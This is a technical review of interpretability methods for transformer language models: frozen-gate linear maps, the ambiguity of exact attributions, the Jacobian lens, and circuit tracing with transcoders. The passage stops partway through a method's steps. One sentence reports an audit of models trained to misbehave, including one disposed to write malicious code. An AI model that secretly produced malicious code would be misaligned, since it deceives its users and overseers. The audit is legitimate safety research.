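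Some of Qwen's vectors decode to words in languages other than the prompt's. For "The fresh bread smelled", the third vector yields several Chinese words for smelling and fragrance, and for "Should help her", the second yields related words in Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese. Golden concludes that Qwen works in a conceptual space shared between languages. The lists fit that idea, but they would also appear if the model had learned similar output vectors for words that are translations of each other. The lookup would then return the Chinese words whenever a direction pointed toward the English ones, whatever computation had produced the direction. One could test this by listing the nearest neighbors of the unembedding vector for the English word "smell" and checking whether the same Chinese words appear without any frozen-gate matrix.

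Qwen's lists of decoded tokens share word fragments across unrelated phrases. The token "e" comes first for "While walking", "To begin" and "The deep water". The fragments "ection" and "eer" appear for both the walking and water phrases, and "eel" appears for both "To begin" and the water phrase. Golden suggests that Qwen has a mode for building words out of parts, but a direction that decodes to the same fragments regardless of the prompt looks more like a constant feature of the model or its vocabulary than a step in predicting the next word. Shuffled prompts would also help here, because a constant direction would still appear after shuffling.

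In his steering trial, Golden inserted a matrix from one prompt into the model's processing of another. This is a different kind of evidence because it changes what the model does.

### A follow-up with known answers

Later in October 2025, *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) applied the approach to networks that predict biological traits from genes. These networks have no biases and use ReLU or a close variant, so the ordinary Jacobian already reproduces their output and no gates need freezing. The article is therefore not a replication of the language-model results. Unlike the language-model work, it includes a test in which the researchers knew the correct answer.

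They simulated traits from genetic variants whose effects they had set, trained a network to predict the traits, and computed its Jacobian for every example in the test set. The average of these Jacobians recovered the true effect of each variant. For pairs of variants, they then averaged the Jacobian over all possible combinations and recovered how strongly the effect of one variant depended on the other. This dependence, which geneticists call epistasis, is a nonlinear property of the network that no single input's Jacobian contains, so they could recover it only by comparing the Jacobians of many inputs.

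Golden and colleagues describe the approach as replacing a hard mathematical problem with a hard data problem. The October paper on language models ends with a similar plan to compute the matrices for many predictions and look for patterns across them. But the approach does not automatically carry over from genes to text. In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian gives both an input's contribution and the output's sensitivity to it, so averaging over many examples can estimate what happens when a variant changes. A transformer's frozen-gate map gives only the contribution. Averaging it over a million sentences would show how much a word tends to contribute to predictions, but not how the predictions would change if the word were different.

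## What an exact reconstruction leaves undetermined

Golden's 64-bit test confirmed that the frozen-gate matrices reproduce a model's output. Many other matrices would pass the same test but attribute the output to different tokens, so preferring the frozen-gate matrices requires a reason other than their accuracy.

### Many matrices fit

For a one-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the condition $Jx = y$ gives 3,072 equations, one for each entry of the output embedding. $J$ has 9,437,184 entries, which leaves 9,434,112 degrees of freedom. If $J$ satisfies the condition, so does $J + N$ for every matrix $N$ with $Nx = 0$.

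One solution requires no knowledge of the network beyond its output:

$$J_0 = \frac{y\,x^T}{x^T x}, \qquad J_0\,x = y\,\frac{x^T x}{x^T x} = y .$$

$J_0$ has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its left singular vector points along $y$, so the unembedding matrix maps it to the model's prediction. Its right singular vector points along $x$, whose nearest neighbor in the vocabulary is the input token. Golden's matrices are not $J_0$, since their stable ranks are slightly above 1. But his main findings were that they have a low stable rank, plausible next words on the output side, and prompt words on the input side. $J_0$ has all of these properties, even though it contains nothing about the model's weights.

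Longer prompts add unknowns without adding equations. The matrices for eight tokens have about 75 million entries in total, but there are still 3,072 equations. For any shares $w_i$ that add up to one, the matrices $J_i = w_i\, y\, x_i^T / (x_i^T x_i)$ reconstruct the output exactly. For example, "the" could have a share of one and every other token a share of zero.

It is also possible to repair any matrix $G$ that fails the test, by adding a rank-one correction:

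$$G + \frac{(y - Gx)\,x^T}{x^T x} .$$

For RMSNorm with unit gains, repairing the ordinary Jacobian gives exactly the frozen-gate map, because

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^T}{\|x\|^2}\right) + \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{x x^T}{\|x\|^2} = \frac{1}{r}\,I .$$

For a network with attention, the two generally differ. The table below compares four exact reconstructions of the two-token toy network, whose output is 7.683 for $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The last column gives the change in output each predicts when the inputs move to $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_2 = 1.9$. The true change is −0.468.

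| Reconstruction | Coefficients | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-gate map | (0.236, 3.724) | 0.236 | 7.447 | −0.325 |
| Repaired ordinary Jacobian | (−0.419, 4.051) | −0.419 | 8.102 | −0.489 |
| Rank-one matrix | (1.537, 3.073) | 1.537 | 6.147 | 0 |
| Everything assigned to $x_1$ | (7.683, 0) | 7.683 | 0 | +1.537 |

The first two rows give different signs for the first token's contribution. The repaired Jacobian also predicts the change better, because its correction has no effect on steps perpendicular to the input $(1, 2)$, and this step is one of them. So the frozen-gate map is neither the only exact matrix nor the best predictor among them.

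The obvious reply is that nobody found the frozen-gate map by solving $Jx = y$. It comes from the model's weights, and the map for the whole network is the composition of the maps for its layers. Composition alone doesn't exclude the trivial matrices, though. If a layer turns $x$ into $h$ and the next turns $h$ into $y$, their rank-one matrices multiply to

$$\frac{y\,h^T}{h^T h}\cdot\frac{h\,x^T}{x^T x} = \frac{y\,x^T}{x^T x},$$

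which is the rank-one matrix for both layers together.

Requiring the reconstruction to use the network's own weights narrows the choice much more. If every learned matrix must appear unchanged, the linear steps are fully determined. If an activation function may only rescale each hidden unit by its own factor, that factor must be $\phi(z)/z$ wherever $z$ isn't zero, which is Golden's frozen gate for Swish and GELU. The same requirement determines the scaling in RMSNorm. These conditions rule out $J_0$ and the repaired Jacobian of the toy network, and leave a choice only where the network multiplies two different functions of its input.

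### The choice of frozen factor

SwiGLU multiplies $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ by a linear term in $x$. Golden freezes $\text{Swish}(Wx)$, reasoning that each activation function contains a linear term in $x$ that can stay variable. But $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ also contains a linear term, since it equals $Wx$ times a sigmoid.

For a single unit with gate input $a$ and linear input $b$, any number $\lambda$ gives an exact reconstruction:

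$$\text{Swish}(a)\,b = \big[\lambda\,\text{sigmoid}(a)\,b\big]\,a + \big[(1-\lambda)\,\text{Swish}(a)\big]\,b ,$$

with the square brackets frozen. At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ the output is 1.462. Golden's choice is $\lambda = 0$, which assigns all of it to $b$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ assigns all of it to $a$. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$ each input gets 0.731, as under the *LibraGrad* rule. Every hidden unit in every layer could have its own $\lambda$ without any loss of accuracy.

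For large positive gate inputs, the unit computes almost exactly $ab$, since $\text{Swish}(10)$ is 9.9995. The two inputs play the same role in this product, so the formula gives little support to the idea, suggested by the name "gate", that one factor controls and the other carries the content.

The frozen-gate method can divide the same product differently between its factors, depending on how a program computes it. If the program multiplies $a$ by $b$ directly, the method freezes one factor and assigns the whole output to the other. Another program could return the same number for every input by computing $\tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$. If each square is treated as a signal multiplied by a frozen copy of itself, the coefficient of $a$ is $b/2$ and the coefficient of $b$ is $a/2$, so the method assigns half the output to each factor.

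A defender can answer that people who want to know how a network works are asking about its program, so a method that couldn't distinguish two programs would be of little use to them. That answers the example with squares, but it doesn't determine $\lambda$, because the SwiGLU program multiplies two numbers without marking either as the content.

Attention is on firmer ground. A head's output is a weighted sum of the values, and the softmax is not a linear function of the keys. Someone who wanted to assign the output to the keys could write each weight as

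$$A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{q_i \cdot k_j}\,(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

and freeze the fraction, but the fraction grows without limit as the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ approaches zero. That is a good reason to prefer the values. In a Llama-style model, then, the serious ambiguity lies in the MLPs.

### Inputs that act only through a gate

Suppose that a unit computes

$$y = \text{sigmoid}(10a)\,b$$

and that $a = b = 1$. The gate is 0.99995, so the output is almost exactly 1. With the gate frozen, the coefficient of $b$ is 0.99995 and the coefficient of $a$ is zero. Yet setting $a$ to −1 closes the gate and leaves an output of 0.00005. An input with no contribution can remove the whole output.

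The ordinary Jacobian hardly does better in this case. The slope with respect to $a$ is 0.00045, because the sigmoid is nearly flat that far from zero. Only a large change to $a$ reveals that the output depends on it. (Near $a = 0$ the slope is 2.5, so there the ordinary Jacobian would show the dependence and the frozen-gate map still wouldn't.)

Something similar happens across tokens. Golden let Llama 3.2 3B write from the start marker alone, which produced "The 201", and computed the start marker's matrix at each step. The start marker's embedding and the model's weights stayed the same, but the matrix changed every time because the gates changed. The later tokens affect the output both through their own contributions and by changing the matrix that acts on the start marker. Golden's sum counts the second effect as part of the start marker's contribution.

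So the information from $a$ does reach the reconstruction, but as a number inside the coefficient of $b$. The best defense of the method accepts this and separates two questions. The output consists of $b$, in the sense that doubling $b$ doubles it and doubling $a$ changes almost nothing. Anyone who also wants to know why the gate was open can ask that separately, and part of the answer is again exact. The input to a gate in an MLP is a dot product $w \cdot h_t$ with the normalized residual stream, and the induction proof applies at every depth, so

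$$w \cdot h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big(w^T M_{ts}\big)\,x_s ,$$

where $M_{ts}$ now includes the frozen normalization before the MLP. This gives each token's contribution to the gate's input. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it breaks down into contributions from pairs of tokens, as in the analysis of queries and keys in attention circuits.

The extension requires a separate breakdown for each gate, and a model has a great many gates. Each gate is also still a nonlinear function of its input. A breakdown of $a = 1$ shows which tokens made it positive, but finding the gate's value at $a = -1$ requires evaluating the sigmoid again.

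### Limits on any additive credit

The problem with $a$ and $b$ also arises under rules other than Golden's. In the same unit, setting either $a$ to −1 or $b$ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. These two losses add up to 2, so no pair of shares that adds up to the output can equal both. When inputs multiply each other, their shares can either add up exactly to the output or match the effect of removing each input, but not both.

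Compromises exist, but they require another choice, which for the Shapley value is a baseline. This rule from game theory switches the inputs from the baseline to their actual values in every possible order and averages the change that each one causes. With a baseline of $a = 0, b = 0$, the shares are about 0.25 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. With a baseline of $a = -1, b = 0$, they are about 0.5 each. Both pairs add up to the output, as does the frozen-gate pair of 0 and 1.

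Now compare two units:

$$y_1 = \text{sigmoid}(10a)\,b, \qquad y_2 = \text{sigmoid}(20 - 10a)\,b .$$

At $a = b = 1$, both units output 0.99995 and have frozen-gate coefficients of 0 and 0.99995. The first unit turns off at $a = -1$ and stays on at $a = 3$, while the second does the reverse. Someone who sees only these coefficients can do no better than chance at guessing which change in $a$ removes the output.

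Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attribution methods with two properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when an input changes. This holds for any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks. The first property is that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. The second is that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. Shapley values have both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can do better than a more elaborate attribution.

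The theorem doesn't strictly apply to frozen-gate contributions, because it assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a model computes. The example with squares shows that frozen-gate contributions also depend on the program that computes the function. In a bias-free transformer they do have the first property, with zero as the baseline, because they add up to the output and the output for all-zero embeddings is zero. They have the second property if two networks run side by side and a final step adds their outputs. The pair $y_1$ and $y_2$ directly shows the failure that the theorem describes, since the two units have identical frozen-gate maps.

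These results limit only what someone can infer from the attribution alone, which is a narrower claim than the word "impossibility" suggests. A researcher who also has the weights can tell $y_1$ from $y_2$ at once, and computing a frozen-gate map requires the weights. Additive shares also come with a guarantee that if the gates stay frozen while a token's embedding is set to zero, the output changes by exactly that token's contribution. In the real model, the gates readjust when a token is removed, and only experiments can show whether they readjust too much for the contribution to predict the effect.

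### Rank of the contributions, rank of the sensitivities

In the toy network, the first token's contribution was positive, although the output's sensitivity to it was negative. Freezing the attention weights can also change the Jacobian's rank. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), which studies attention models that forecast time series, shows that the term removed by freezing can raise the rank of the ordinary Jacobian.

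Its example is an attention head without a softmax, in which the first entry of each token is the value and the second sets the attention weight. The head multiplies each token's two entries and averages the products. For the tokens $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, the output is $(1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1)/2 = 2.5$.

| | Token 1, first entry | Token 1, second entry | Token 2, first entry | Token 2, second entry |
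|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Frozen-attention coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With one row per token, the frozen coefficients form a matrix of rank one and the derivatives form a matrix of rank two. The frozen coefficients times the inputs give 2.5, and the derivatives times the inputs give 5. Since the formula treats the two entries alike, freezing the first entries instead of the second would also give 2.5, but the second entries would then get all the credit.

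The stable ranks behind Golden's statement that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces" describe contributions with the gates held constant. Even if one direction dominates the matrix of contributions, the output may respond to changes in many directions, because changes in the other directions can alter the gates. Finding out how many directions the output responds to would require computing the spectrum of the ordinary Jacobian at the same inputs.

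### The Jacobian lens

A method introduced in July 2026 starts from sensitivity. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It takes the ordinary Jacobian from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$, and averages it over many prompts and positions:

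$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}_{t}} .$$

To read an activation at layer $\ell$, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, then normalize the product and apply the unembedding matrix and a softmax, as the model does with its final vector. This gives a list of words for that activation.

| | Frozen-gate map | Jacobian lens |
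|---|---|---|
| Gates during differentiation | Fixed | Free to change |
| Prompts | One | Average over many |
| Matrices | One per input token, new for each prompt | One per layer, the same for every prompt |
| Reproduces the output | Yes, to rounding error | No |
| Measures | What each token adds to the output | Which words a small change to the activation tends to promote |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, discusses the lens under the heading "Decoding Computational Dispositions". A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, which is closer to sensitivity than to contribution.

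The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, which is the product of the transposed matrix $J_\ell^T$ and the word's unembedding vector. Researchers can add this direction to an activation, remove it, or swap it for another word's. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that the word lists were interpretable and the edits effective in a continuous band of middle layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an audit of two models trained to misbehave, in which the lens listed "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code.

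### What the average keeps and what it loses

Averaging derivatives across prompts can show that an input matters even when its derivative at a particular prompt is nearly zero. For the unit $y = \text{sigmoid}(10a)\,b$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is nearly zero at $a = 1$. If $b$ stays at 1 and $a$ ranges evenly from −1 to 1 across prompts, the average derivative is 0.50, because many prompts are near $a = 0$, where the gate switches and the derivative is large.

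If $b$ is instead 1 in half the prompts and −1 in the other half, the effect of $a$ has opposite signs in the two halves and averages to zero. The dependence is as strong as before in every prompt, but the lens would not detect it.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why an average of local slopes might describe a network globally. By Stein's identity, if the inputs are Gaussian, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the function. For other distributions the two can differ. With $b = 1$ and $a$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 0.50 and the least-squares slope is about 0.73.

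In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object that the activations of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They add that an average of matrices need not resemble any of them. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ each have a stable rank of 1.01, but their average has two equal singular values and a stable rank of 2. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open-weight models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 14B, and found that the spectrum of the average differed from those of the individual matrices. Golden's plan to look for patterns across many frozen-gate maps would face the same problem if he averaged the maps.

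Their theory describes which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction $v$ of length one, the response of the averaged matrix is a product of three numbers:

$$\|J v\| = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v) .$$

$a(v)$ is the average size of the response to a change along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the responses agree across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. The topic of a document would score high on $\rho_\tau$, while the grammatical type of a word, which changes from one word to the next, would score low. In the example with $b = \pm 1$, $\rho_c$ is zero.

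Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by three hidden states. They varied how fast each state changed from token to token. The lens ranked the states in the order the theory predicted in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Because the evidence comes from small models on an easy task, it supports the mathematics more than it supports any particular interpretation of a large model.

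They also prove that a direction selected by the lens can account for any fraction, however small, of the variation in the activations. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the directions from the lens never explained more than 10 percent of that variation. Similarly, a large singular value in Golden's spectra need not mean a large contribution.

Several groups have changed how the lens takes its average. Yan and colleagues found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions made the lens better at reading out intermediate concepts. Ostrow and colleagues weight the later positions by a wave of adjustable frequency, which lets the lens pick out both fast-changing and slow-changing information. Both variants still differentiate through the attention weights. Freezing those weights and averaging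 over the same prompts would give a lens that captures only the information that attention copies. The difference between this lens and the ordinary one would measure how much of the readout depends on queries and keys.

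## Circuit analysis with attention and normalization frozen

Circuit researchers were freezing attention weights before Golden built his frozen-gate maps. They look for circuits, which are groups of network parts that work together to produce a particular behavior. Golden froze every gate and got one matrix per input token, whereas circuit researchers freeze only some of the gates so they can follow a prediction through its intermediate steps. They then look for a separate explanation of the frozen gates.

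### Attention-only transformers as sums of paths

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They imagined running such a model twice on the same text, recording every head's attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. In the second run, the next-token scores are a linear function of the input tokens.

Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the $j$-th input token and zeros everywhere else, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. For a model with one attention layer, multiplying out the layers gives

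$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^{h} W_V^{h} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

Each term is a path from a token to the scores. The term without a head is the direct path. It can only encode which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term passes through one head $h$.

A second layer adds paths through two heads in a row. With twelve heads per layer, a two-layer model has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^L$ paths, so one with 28 layers of 24 heads would have about $10^{39}$.

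Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer paths matter by running the two-layer model several times with its original attention weights. They first kept the heads' outputs out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. They then inserted the outputs saved from each run into the next, which each time added paths through one more head. Paths through two heads barely improved the model's predictions.

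### Where a head attends and what it copies

Only $A^h_{ij}$ in the formula depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues call the fixed matrix in brackets the head's output-value (OV) circuit. It gives the effect that attending to a particular earlier token has on every possible next token. A second matrix, the query-key (QK) circuit $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

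This split allows predictions about texts that nobody has run through the model. Suppose one head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit adds 4 to the scores of "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep". The head then adds 2 to the score of the last word in the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also in the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" by reading the weights. A frozen-gate map for one prompt contains only the products of attention weights and OV circuits, so it wouldn't reveal the error in the other phrases.

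In deeper models, a head can use an earlier head's output in its query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Freezing the attention weights preserves only V-composition, because queries and keys affect the output only through the weights.

The most important circuit Elhage and colleagues found depends on K-composition. Take a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". A first-layer head attends to the preceding token, so it records at the position of "Sally" that "Aunt" came before. A second-layer head, called an induction head, includes this information in its key. The last "Aunt" supplies a matching query, so the head attends to "Sally" and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token. With attention weights frozen, the linear reconstruction attributes this increase to "Sally" and none of it to the earlier "Aunt", even though that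 token directed the head there. The ordinary Jacobian can also miss the earlier token's effect, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, when a head attends very confidently the softmax is nearly flat and the gradient through the key is small.

(They later corrected a software error in their diagram of how the heads compose. The corrected version still has the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

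### Why MLPs blocked the extension

Elhage and colleagues wrote that GELU kept them from linearizing the MLPs as they had the attention layers. Golden's proof shows that freezing the GELU gates solves this algebraic problem. A neuron with a frozen gate is similar to an attention head with frozen weights, since both multiply a fixed matrix by a number that depends on the text.

Paths through MLPs are harder to interpret than OV circuits. An OV circuit connects words to words, but a path through an MLP goes through a particular neuron, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Leaving MLPs out of the analysis would exclude about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

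With attention frozen and normalization ignored, the input to each neuron is a linear function of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. If people could replace the neurons with units they understood, they could compute the connections between those units exactly.

### From transcoders to a local replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took this route at Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs with units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the imitated MLP output are

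$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. Training reduces the error in $\hat y^\ell$ and penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

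The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

With the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token in only half of the test cases. The test excluded cases that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

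To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" with two further changes. They freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and position, they also add an error vector, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. The resulting model has the same activations and output as the original.

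This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features are good. If every feature were zero, the error vectors would contain the entire output of the MLPs and the match would still be exact. Like the net bias in a denoiser with additive constants, the error vectors complete the sum but have no source in the input.

### Exact edges

Ameisen and colleagues draw the local replacement model as an attribution graph. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error vectors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

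$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. A backward pass through the original model gives this derivative, with the attention weights, the denominators and the MLP outputs all detached. In Golden's method the backward pass continues through each MLP along its linear path. Here it stops at the MLPs, because the features have taken their place, and only the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits connect one feature to another. The derivative is thus a sum over paths, as in Elhage and colleagues' expansion.

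The input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 0.5 receives 1.0 from feature A, −0.6 from feature B, 0.4 from a token embedding and 0.1 from an error vector. The sum is 0.9, which exceeds the threshold, so the activation is 0.9. The only nonlinear step left in the graph is the comparison with the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behavior explained by about 20 percent. They then group similar features by hand.

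The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path to this output from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a "D" in the right place, and these activate features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which their method does not explain.

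### How much the error terms hold

To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node to sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. Two scores describe how much the graph depends on error vectors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens. The replacement score is the share of total influence that traces back to the input tokens through features alone.

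The following figures are for example graphs from transcoders with 10 million features. In a per-layer transcoder, the simpler design, a feature writes only to its own layer.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

With the better design, error vectors supply a fifth of the inputs to important nodes, and 39 percent of the influence on the output starts from them. Path length roughly connects these two figures. If a path traced backward avoids an error vector with probability 0.80 at each step, it avoids them for 2.3 steps with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. The same calculation for the per-layer design gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from shorter paths, since the two designs imitate the MLPs about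 equally well at each step.

Shorter paths can also misrepresent the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. The original model may repeat and strengthen the information in every layer, in which case the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

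On unusual text, errors can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error vectors, so they couldn't find out where the refusal came from.

### Perturbation experiments

The local replacement model could produce the right activations through a different mechanism than the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. For "36+59=", the Haiku graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. Doing the same to the features for the 9 produced 91,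 although 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed every feature in each graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72.

A third test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are responsible, because in the original model a denominator grows when a disturbance makes the residual stream longer, which dampens the disturbance.

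These experiments are a limited test because Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed in the original model too, so the tests couldn't detect effects that depend on changing where a head attends. They note that an experiment under this condition is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, and that only the effects further downstream are a real test. In the case studies, they also picked the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. The correlation of 0.72 is evidence for the paths between features given the attention weights, but it doesn't show how well the graph predicts the model when those weights can change.

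### What partial freezing adds

| | Frozen-gate map | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and normalization denominators | Fixed | Fixed |
| MLPs | Original neurons with fixed gates | Learned features with working thresholds, plus fixed errors |
| Steps between input and output | Multiplied together into one matrix per token | Separate nodes with labels |
| Part of the output with no source in the input | None in a bias-free model | The share that starts from error vectors |
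| Training needed | None | A transcoder for each model |

The local replacement model can respond to large changes because its thresholds still operate. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, removing feature A lowers the sum from 0.9 to −0.1, and the receiving feature switches off. If its gate were frozen open, its activation would become −0.1, and it would subtract what it normally adds. Removing an input can also switch a feature on. A feature that receives 0.9 from one source and −0.6 from another is off, and removing the negative source switches it on, whereas a gate frozen shut would keep it off.

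With attention and normalization frozen, the local replacement model is piecewise linear, like a bias-free ReLU denoiser with added constants, whereas the transformer itself is only pointwise linear. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, the local model's ordinary Jacobian gives its exact response to a change.

The additional structure requires a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Golden's matrices for a short prompt take seconds to compute. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for generating the graphs on popular open-weight models.

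The graphs also leave out features that are off, even when their being off is the explanation. In Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model invents an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

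The largest gap in these graphs comes from freezing attention. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens after "(b)" but omitted how the model determined that 1945 was correct. For the text about Aunt Sally, the graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omitted the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

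### Explaining the attention scores

The frozen attention weights can be explained separately. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is a sum over pairs of earlier components' outputs at the two positions:

$$x_d^T\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} o_{m,d}^T\, \Omega\, o_{n,s}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^T W_K ,$$

where $o_{m,d}$ is the output of component $m$ at position $d$, and the normalization and the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ are absorbed into the symbols. Each pair contributes a definite amount. The difficulty is their number. With 235 active features at each of two positions, there are already about 55,000 pairs for every head.

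*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This fills the gap that Ameisen and colleagues had described four months earlier.

Other groups look for fewer and simpler terms. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable low-dimensional parts. A head gives a high score when query and key features align in one of these parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) proposes describing features with written rules instead of judging them from text examples, and criticizes earlier circuit work for treating attention as a constant. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026),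 in *HeadVis*, built an interactive viewer for studying what individual heads do.

### Prompt-specific circuits with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the causes of attention without training any replacement. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head that attends from one token to another and works as follows:

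1. Split the residual vector at each of the two positions into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and the token embedding.
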